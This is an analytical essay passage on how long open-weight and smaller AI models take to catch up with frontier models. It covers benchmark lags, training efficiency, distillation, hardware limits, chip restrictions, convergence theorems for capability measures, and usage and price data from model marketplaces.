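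Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that when it changed its Intelligence Index in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, though the models themselves had not changed. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, but the new version also contains different kinds of task, so the private material may explain only part of the increase. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of difficult academic questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, but came first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

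Users' experience also suggests that benchmarks understate how long open models take to catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but their research firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. The newsletter Interconnects also doubts that the Intelligence Index represents the true frontier, and expects open models to stay close mainly in coding, where models can train on plenty of public code and computers can check the results.

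A follower's lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day the follower is released and grows by a day every day until a better follower arrives. Raschka notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had risen from 64 days to 93 by December 3. If a new open leader came out every four months, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about four months. Estimates based on release days are therefore lower than estimates that average the lag over time.

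All of these estimates also give the age of the level that open models have reached, not how long open models will take to match the newest record. The average excludes any level that no open model has reached yet, however long ago it was set. If lags are getting longer, the published figures will be slow to show it.

Smaller models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at open models that fit on one top-end gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. On average, they lagged the frontier by 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on Chatbot Arena. Epoch AI thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

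The fourth premise holds up well for the levels that followers have matched so far, with a delay of months rather than years. But this is evidence only about the best follower, and few open models are the best when they appear. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 beat every open model before them. A short lag means that people could download a nearly current model, but the median open model could still be much further behind.

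### Efficiency helps the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level on the same budget.

Suppose a level of capability costs $100 million to reach, and two developers have budgets of $100 million and $10 million. If training becomes ten times as efficient, that level costs $10 million and the second developer can reach it. But the leader's $100 million now buys training that would have cost $1 billion, so the leader stays ahead even as the older capability spreads.

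Shared efficiency gains can therefore explain why followers keep reaching old records, but the lag should shrink only if something helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks for such a mechanism, which would have to overcome a large difference in spending on compute (processing power). In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), combined.

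### Training with less compute

If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of E each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's current level after

ln(10) / ln(E) years

The answer depends heavily on E, and estimates of it vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. A later analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. For each score on the Intelligence Index, it measured how fast the smallest amount of compute any model had so far needed to reach that score fell. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

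| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to make up a tenfold disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 57-fold | 7 months |

The measured lags of open models fit the higher estimates better, but this evidence isn't conclusive because followers' budgets also grow. Even at the threefold rate, a developer that quadrupled its compute every year would make up the disadvantage in 11 months.

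The higher estimates drew criticism for varying widely, from only a twofold fall a year at one score level to about a 30,000-fold fall at another. One critic suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were skewing the results because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, which made later models look efficient by comparison. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point.

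Other objections remained. Later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions. Many are also reasoning models, which need less training compute partly because they use more each time they answer. These factors make catching up appear to take less compute than it does. The analysis's final estimate was a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic agreed that threefold was too low, and made a forecast for one score level that implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year. The two estimates were therefore fairly close, although the interval is too wide to rule out much.

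*Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026) uses earlier generations of models to estimate the upper percentiles of benchmark scores for a given amount of pre-training compute, then checks those estimates against later generations. The percentiles were mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where later models kept scoring higher for the same compute. If this pattern is general, a follower with little compute can catch up quickly in mathematics, but in other areas it mostly has to wait until it can get more compute.

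The choice of statistic may explain part of the disagreement. The 16-fold and 57-fold figures are based on only the most efficient model at each level, so one model tuned to the benchmarks can shift them. One outlier has less effect on a percentile of many models.

### Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the mechanism that most clearly favours followers. It gives them thousands of worked solutions to problems that the leader had to discover how to solve. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

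Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into a smaller one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

How much ability survives depends on the size of the student and on the test. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and Epoch AI compares it with students of four sizes:

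| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scores 86% as high as its teacher on MATH, but only 36% as high on AIME, a harder mathematics test. Judged by MATH alone, it would seem to have almost caught up.

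Leading developers also use distillation to make their own cheaper models. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Distilled models are also more likely to be tuned to a specific set of benchmarks, which is consistent with the longer lags on private tests.

Distillation can't eliminate the lag. A developer that is catching up has to wait until it can use the stronger model, then collect that model's outputs and train on them. It probably also has to do its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many kinds of problems.

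### Better hardware

Cheaper and faster chips lower the cost of training for everyone who can buy them, so they have the same two effects as better algorithms. They also decide what people can run at home, and the main limit there is memory. Epoch AI adds up three uses of a graphics card's memory:

memory needed = parameters + text in progress + overhead

A parameter compressed to about four bits takes up roughly 0.54 bytes of memory. The text being processed takes 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) if it is about 8,000 tokens long, and overhead takes another 2. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on its successor, the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. A user who buys the newer card can therefore run a model about 50% larger, even without better algorithms.

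Reasoning models use up some of this gain because they generate so much text. With 20,000 tokens in progress, the text would need about 15 gibibytes of memory, lowering the newer card's limit to about 25 billion parameters. The largest open models far exceed either limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. Most people can use models of this size only through a hosting company, even though the models are open.

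### Copying published ideas

Followers can also copy the leader's methods by reading published papers, studying open models, or hiring people who know them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing it, despite limited public information. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI released its first. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took roughly a tenth of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

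Knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to use its limited compute. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. Leaders also learn from followers, because they read the same papers and can study open models in detail.

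Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then the others work out how it did so and close the gap. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. By their account, this time has halved with each era, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents.

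Three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model counts as the first of its era. The 4.8 months run from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model took six months to match GPT-5.2. A model that matches the first of an era may still trail the current leader, because the best models may have improved several times since.

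### Models the public can't use

All these lags start when a closed model, or at least its scores, became public. Developers have stronger models before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days after Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

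Some models never reach the general public. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos to selected users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI also have internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

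If the best internal model is h months ahead of the public frontier, and open models are L months behind that frontier, open models are L + h months behind the best internal model. With L at four months and h at 114 days, the total is nearly eight months. Open developers also hold models back, but usually for less time. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Moonshot published test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. On the new Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 46 and the best open models available to download scored 32, so for about a week open models were 12 points behind the leader if Kimi counted as open and 26 points behind if it didn't.

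A constant release delay h makes the true lag longer than the measured lag but doesn't affect its trend. Cloutier and colleagues make roughly this point when they note that long delays before release are nothing new. A growing h is more misleading, because it can make open models appear to catch up. If the leading companies stopped releasing models today, open models would match the best released models within months and the measured lag would fall to zero, however fast the companies' internal models were improving. The true lag might even grow, because followers couldn't distil the unreleased models.

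Which frontier to use depends on the question. A forecast of what ordinary users will have next year should start from the public frontier, because they don't benefit from a company's internal model until the developer releases it or uses it to build something else. Somebody preparing for AI-assisted hacking needs to measure from an earlier point, before public release. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from an early version of Mythos and from GPT-5.5. It warns that the lag it found of four to seven months doesn't predict when, or whether, open models will make the same jumps.

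### Restrictions on chips and distillation

Most of the leading open models come from China, so American policy could lengthen the lag. Chinese developers have got around limits on chip imports by renting computing power in other Asian countries, and in November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September. The article cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has already postponed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure also takes into account the leading companies' stronger defences against distillation, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of the rental rules alone.

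The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. A follower that loses half its compute has to wait for the compute needed to halve again. That takes three months if the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, two months at 57-fold, and more than seven at threefold, so the restriction causes a much longer delay when efficiency is improving slowly. The loss could be smaller than half, since DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips.

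Longer waits between open releases would raise the average lag even if each new open model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a new open leader came out every eight months instead of every four, the average lag would grow by two months.

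## Whether the gap closes depends on the measure

Followers have matched old records within months partly because they kept raising their own budgets. The fourth premise faces a harder test when the follower's budget never grows while the leader spends several times more every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even this follower eventually performs almost as well as the leader, as measured by loss in predicting text, where lower is better.

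### A fixed budget against a growing one

Both developers start with the same compute. Better chips and better algorithms then help them equally, but only the leader increases its spending. Loss falls as a power of compute towards a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Subtracting the leader's loss from the follower's removes the floor and leaves

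loss gap = A × ((g_a × g_h)^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((g_a × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀)^(−α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| t | Years since the two developers had equal compute | |
| C₀ | Starting compute | 10^20 operations, costing about $1,000 |
| g_h | Yearly gain from better chips, shared | 1.4-fold |
| g_a | Yearly gain from better algorithms, shared | 2.8-fold |
| g_i | Yearly growth in the leader's spending | 3.57-fold |
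| α | How steeply loss falls with compute | 0.155 |
| A | Constant that sets the scale | 1,070 |
| L₀ | The floor | 1.7 |

The follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold, so the follower's loss above the floor shrinks by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%.

| Year | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap | Leader's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
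| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | $3,570 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | $46,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | $340 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | $114 trillion |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader has little left to gain while the follower is still improving. The date of the peak depends on α but not on the starting budget. An older estimate of α, 0.057, would put the peak at about nine years. The last row is impossible in practice, since $114 trillion is roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

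The follower falls further behind in time even as the gap shrinks. It needs 1.9 years to gain as much effective compute as the leader gains in one, so it reaches the leader's year-one level after 1.9 years and the leader's year-ten level after 19. These times are the same on any measure that depends only on effective compute. A follower with a fixed budget eventually reaches every level, but not within the limited delay that the fourth premise requires. According to the argument, though, the delay eventually stops mattering on measures such as loss.

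### Evidence from prices and model sizes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson looked for this convergence in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best model overall. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training budget, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or widening.

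The price result is weak evidence about poor developers, because a rich developer can train a cheap model. It is stronger evidence about customers who pay a fixed price, whom the paper models separately. The paper assumes that running costs fall ninefold each year, which lets a customer run a model nine times larger for the same price. A model that size corresponds to about 81 times the training compute. Better algorithms multiply this by 2.8, so the combined effect is like a 227-fold yearly increase in training compute. This is far above the leader's 14-fold increase, so the customer is soon running the best model available.

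By the same arithmetic, the customer gains on the leader only if running costs fall more than 2.2-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models by their scores on the science test GPQA Diamond and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group, fast enough for the customer to gain, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A customer who pays a fixed price is in a much better position than a developer with a fixed budget, as long as someone else pays for the training.

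### Why a ceiling closes the gap

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Meek Models*, replaces loss with any smooth measure that never falls as compute rises. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers on that measure tends to zero whenever their compute grows exponentially at different rates, and "mighty" otherwise.

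Their first theorem is that every measure with a ceiling is meek. The follower's compute also grows without limit, so its score approaches the same ceiling as the leader's. If the ceiling is 100, the leader can be at most two points ahead when the follower reaches 98, and at most 0.1 points ahead when the follower reaches 99.9.

Their second theorem covers measures without a ceiling. For a well-behaved measure of this kind, the gap tends to zero if and only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (all logarithms here are natural). The growth rates from *Meek Models* show why.

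- The first logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. The leader's log C rises by 2.64 a year and the follower's by 1.37, so the gap between them widens by 1.27 every year.
- The ratio between the two lines settles at 2.64 / 1.37, or about 1.93.
- The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, log 1.93, which is 0.66. On a measure equal to log log C, the leader therefore ends up ahead by a constant 0.66.

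Any other measure can be plotted against log log C. The two developers end up 0.66 apart on the horizontal axis, so the gap in the measure is about 0.66 times the slope of the curve, and it closes if the slope tends to zero. This can happen even if the measure has no ceiling, as with the square root of log log C, which keeps rising but flattens as it does.

"Well behaved" means that this slope eventually only rises or only falls. Without that condition, a measure could rise in jumps of equal size, separated by longer and longer flat stretches. Its average growth could be as slow as you like, but the leader would still be ahead by a full jump each time it reached a new level first.

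Very few useful measures without a ceiling could grow as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.13 when compute increases ten-million-fold, from 10^20 to 10^27 operations. In practice, whether the gap closes nearly always depends on whether the measure has a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index has none, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that it correlates strongly with log C. If that relationship continued, a follower with a fixed budget would fall further behind on the index every year.

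### The same two systems on different measures

Suppose the leader's error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, while the follower's falls from 20% to 4%. The leader's advantage in accuracy on single steps shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3. But by the compounding formula for long tasks, the number of steps the leader can complete with 50% success rises from 6.6 to 69, while the follower's rises from 3.1 to 17, so that gap grows from about 3.5 steps to about 52.

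The last column below repeats the same proportional improvements and adds a third measure, success on a task of exactly 20 steps.

| | Start | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's error per step | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Follower's error per step | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Gap in accuracy on one step | 10 points | 3 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in success on a 20-step task | 11 points | 38 points | 13 points |
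| Gap in 50% task length | 3.5 steps | 52 steps | 607 steps |

The success rate on the 20-step task cannot exceed 100%, so the gap must eventually close, but it more than triples first. A reader who saw only the first two columns could easily and wrongly conclude that the gap will widen forever.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found something similar in real models. They had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, with every step of the plan supplied. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. By the compounding formula, both lengths correspond to accuracy above 99.8% per step, so a test of single steps would barely separate the two models.

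Sinha and colleagues also show that the error rate can rise during a task. Non-reasoning models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, so they would do worse on long tasks than their first-step accuracy suggests. Reasoning models didn't have this problem.

### Chess and chatbot ratings

Fogelson and colleagues also use chess as an example. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a far more powerful program would have almost the same win rate against humans. Measured playing strength can keep rising, though, because programs can also play each other.

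In a standard model of contests, a player of strength x beats a player of strength y with probability x / (x + y), ignoring draws. If the human champion has a strength of 1 and two programs have strengths of 100 and 1,000, the programs beat the champion 99.0% and 99.9% of the time. If the programs' strengths rise to 10,000 and 1,000,000, both win more than 99.98% of games against the champion, but the stronger program's win rate against the weaker one rises from 91% to 99%.

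Strength may also be bounded. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson note that gains may diminish as programs approach perfect play, and two programs that both played chess perfectly would be equally strong.

Arena's chatbot ratings use the same kind of scale, which has no ceiling, but the leader's advantage has been shrinking. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured how far the leader was ahead of lower-ranked models, averaged over eight categories such as coding and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the lead over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%.

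This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the developers near the top of Arena aren't on fixed budgets. Part of the fall may also come from the growing number of models, since 10th place is closer to the top when there are more models, even if the quality of new models hasn't changed. If voters ask questions that many models already answer well, better models can't score much higher.

Raman and colleagues show that such gaps must vanish if further investment brings ever smaller gains and developers keep making enough progress in the categories where they trail. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it has some support in the data. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed in a category, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points there, after adjusting for the category, the quarter and the developer's usual strengths. A gap on an unbounded scale can widen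 forever, but it won't necessarily do so.

### What could keep the follower behind

The follower in *Meek Models* depends on shared progress, but leading companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the long-run result holds as long as some progress is shared. That is correct, but the gap can take much longer to narrow. If the leader shared none of its algorithmic gains and the follower benefited only from better chips, the loss gap would take about 41 years to fall to 0.1, compared with about nine years if algorithms were shared.

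So it matters how much progress comes from secret methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. Adjusted for guessing, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 30% for the best early model, Llama 2 70B, to 85% for the best late one, GPT-4.5. More compute was enough to explain the whole rise. Shared progress contributed about a quarter as much as compute, and company-specific methods about a tenth as much.

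Companies' secret methods mattered more among small, efficient models. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and these methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did, which puts followers with small budgets at a disadvantage. The study is limited because it relies on outside estimates of compute for many closed models and leaves out reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that leading companies can run more of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

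Even published algorithms may help the leader more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with older LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate that algorithms improved efficiency about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 at the largest compute budgets, but perhaps only 20-fold at very small ones.

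Fogelson and colleagues answer that this is equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending, which leaves the theorems intact. Their answer is sound for the distant future, but a small developer would be wrong to expect the formula's 2.8-fold yearly gain over the next decade. The evidence for this is also tentative, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the larger figures are extrapolations.

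Growth in spending may also slow or stop. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure is meek under exponential growth in compute if and only if it is meek when compute grows more slowly, as a power of time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that even if spending stops growing completely after five years, the loss gap hardly changes.

After five years the leader spends 580 times as much as the follower. If that ratio then stayed fixed, the lag would stop growing at about 4.7 years, and the gap in log C would stop widening too. A follower with a fixed budget gets the limited delay that the fourth premise requires only if the leader's spending stops growing. It may well stop, because investors have less reason to fund ever larger training runs if the resulting lead is temporary.

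Some rewards go only to the best performer, however small its lead. If a government awards a contract to the developer whose model scores highest, a developer with a 99.99% accurate model wins the whole contract over one with a 99.98% accurate model. Fogelson and colleagues concede that their framework can't describe rewards that depend on rank, except where luck affects the outcome and a win rate makes sense. Convergence on a bounded measure therefore doesn't mean that developers' incomes will converge. But the losing model is still nearly as useful as the winner, so this is a bigger problem for developers than for the claim that typical capability rises.

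The most serious limitation for anyone planning a few years ahead is that the gap may widen before it shrinks. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this and publish code for a stylized example in which both developers start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, the leader's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, and the follower progresses 55% as fast.

| Task length for a human | Largest gap in success rate | When it occurs |
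|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | Start of 2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | Late 2026 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | Start of 2028 |

The gap on four-hour tasks falls to 8 points by March 2033. Over the same five years, the gap in the 50% time horizon grows from 27 hours to about 14,000 hours. Actual time horizons have recently grown faster than in this example, so the dates are only illustrative. But the order of the peaks is informative, because the gap peaks later and at a higher level on longer tasks. On hard work that AI has only begun to do, the gap can therefore grow for years even if a theorem shows that it eventually closes.

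### Choosing a measure for a purpose

A benchmark's ceiling may come from the test rather than the work it is meant to represent. The choice of measure should depend on who will use the system and what a further improvement would be worth to them. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. For this engineer, the appropriate measure is the success rate at a fixed task length, and its ceiling is real because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so a better measure is the length of task the AI can complete, which has no obvious ceiling.

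Many dangerous uses of AI have a capability threshold. If a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm, so what matters most is when cheap models reach that threshold. But if attackers and defenders both use AI, the gap in capability between their models matters, as it does when two chess programs play each other.

Error rates are harder to compare, because the gap between them can reasonably be measured as a difference or as a ratio. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much compute. At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, the leader would halve its errors every 1.7 years and the follower every 3.3. A user with a fixed number of small tasks should care about how many extra mistakes the cheaper model makes, which tends to zero. An operator that keeps adding tasks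 as errors become rarer should care about the ratio of the two error rates, which grows without limit.

The harm from each error can also change. If a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times as much harm, expected harm rises by 50%. A benchmark that measures only how often models misbehave would still show an improvement.

Finally, the units need to be meaningful over the whole range. Human working time is a natural unit for a manager deciding what to delegate, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that it may not be the best scale of difficulty. Existing tasks take humans up to about 30 hours, and within that range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of time, but this may not hold for longer tasks. If a 300-hour project is mostly ten 30-hour projects in a row, a model that can complete a 30-hour project might need only a small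 improvement to complete the 300-hour one. A large gap in hours would then reflect only a small difference in ability.

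## What is released and what people actually use

Better models help ordinary users only if people switch to them, which is the argument's fifth premise. The best evidence comes from software developers, whose choices are unusually easy to observe. Demirer and colleagues found that the model used for the median token improved a lot during 2025 but stayed well below the best available model.

Their main source is the model marketplace OpenRouter. They scraped its public usage pages and searched the Internet Archive for copies to get a daily token count for each model from January 2025. They then matched each model to its score on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, expressed here on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated the distribution of scores among models released in the previous six months and the distribution across all use, weighted by tokens.

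| | Earlier | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.08 (GPT-3.5 Turbo), then 0.24 (GPT-4) | over 0.7 |
| Median new model | about 0.1 (when GPT-3.5 came out) | over 0.4 |
| Median token | 0.30 (January 2025) | 0.44 |
| 90th-percentile token | | about 0.6 |

Since GPT-3.5, the record score has risen by more than 0.6, and the median new model's score has risen by about half as much. The spread widened because developers kept releasing weak models alongside strong ones, but the median new model now scores about four times as high as it did then.

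The models people use also became more capable. By January 2025, the median token came from a model that scored higher than GPT-4, which had set the record less than two years earlier, in March 2023. But in December 2025, about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or lower, at least 0.1 below the best model's score.

Missing scores make the median for new models much less certain than the median for tokens. The index covers models that handled 87.2% of OpenRouter's tokens. If all the other tokens came from very weak models, the true median token would sit at the 43rd percentile of the scored ones, and if they all came from very strong models, it would sit at the 57th, which is a tolerable error. But the index covers only 48.9% of the models themselves. If it covers a similar share of new releases, the true median new model could be weaker than every scored model. Testers mostly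 skip obscure models, so the true figure for the median new model is probably below 0.4.

### Why most use stays below the frontier

Many jobs don't need the best model. Somebody who translates product descriptions, for example, gains little from a model that can do research mathematics. From early November to early December 2025, the average score of the models used for programming was 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation.

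Customers also paid very different prices depending on the task. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization but $0.17 for translation. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign of how much each group values capability. That can't be the whole explanation, because customers paid only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes are expensive.

The price of any given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. For models as good as GPT-4, this took about two years, which means the price halved about every two and a half months. In an extract that asator reproduces in *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues argue that such falls remove one of the usual obstacles to a new technology. Steam power and electricity needed expensive infrastructure.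 A company can use a language model with just an account and a few lines of code, although reorganizing its work around the model is still slow.

The thousandfold figure probably overstates what customers saved. It is based on the price of the cheapest model at each benchmark score, and some cheap models are better at benchmarks than at real work. It also compares prices per token, and a reasoning model can use many times more tokens to answer the same question.

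As prices fell, customers on OpenRouter mostly got better models rather than paying less per token. During 2025 the average price paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the median token's score rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

The newest and best models don't seem to get cheaper in the same way. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted curves to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but showed no steady trend among flagships. The evidence is thin, since the curve explains only 19% of the variation even for the cheapest models. Du also sorted models into tiers partly by price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price fell far enough could drop out of its tier, and the flagship trend would then leave out that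 fall.

Still, the pattern fits how the big developers set prices. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If last year's level of capability keeps getting cheaper while the price of the best models stays the same, a customer whose fixed budget is below that price will be able to buy better models over time, but never the best one.

### How readily people switch

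People on OpenRouter switch to new models quickly. The ten most-used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost exactly as much as use of the new model rose, and rival models lost hardly any traffic. Many customers evidently upgraded within the same product line without comparing alternatives.

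But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and other customers may be slower to switch. Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In a typical month, more than half of these companies used only one model, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their traffic to one model. Few of them were spreading their work across models to use the best one for each task, though this doesn't prove that they were slow to upgrade.

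Old models also stay in use after better ones arrive. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for open-weight models on a Chinese routing service in the last quarter of 2025. The largest share, 32%, still went to DeepSeek-V3 and R1, although V3.1 and V3.2 were available. A company that has tested a model and adjusted its prompts to suit it has good reason to keep using it. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, one quarter's data can't show how long users take to switch.

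### The move to cheap models in 2026

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, put open-weight models at about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and described roughly 30% as an equilibrium. But by June 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone handled more than half of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Sacra also puts their share at only about 2% in mid-2025, which looks too low, because Demirer and colleagues found that DeepSeek alone peaked at 20% around then.

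A similar shift occurred on a second marketplace. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports on AI Gateway, the company's service for routing requests from finished applications. Open-weight models rose from 11% of its tokens in April 2026 to 29% in June, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much, on average, as one from an open model, so weighting models by spending instead of tokens makes open models count for much less.

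This shift doesn't necessarily mean that people were using worse models. The investor Tunguz matched the most popular models on OpenRouter to their Intelligence Index scores for the week of August 10, 2026. Six models handled about 80% of the tokens in the published rankings, and their usage-weighted average score was about 77% of the best available. They cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

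In Demirer and colleagues' data, the model that produced the median token in December 2025 scored at most 63% as high as the best model. The top score had also risen by August 2026, so the typical token on OpenRouter probably came from a better model than it had eight months earlier, even though far more of the traffic went to cheap models.

The two percentages are only roughly comparable because one is a median across all scored models and the other is an average across six popular ones, which leaves out many less popular models that may be weaker. The index also changed. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 replaced some benchmarks and gave its top model, GPT-5.2, a score of 51, while the best model had scored over 70 on the old version. A model that scores 77% of the record does not necessarily do 77% of the work, because the ratio depends on how hard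 the questions are and can change when the test changes.

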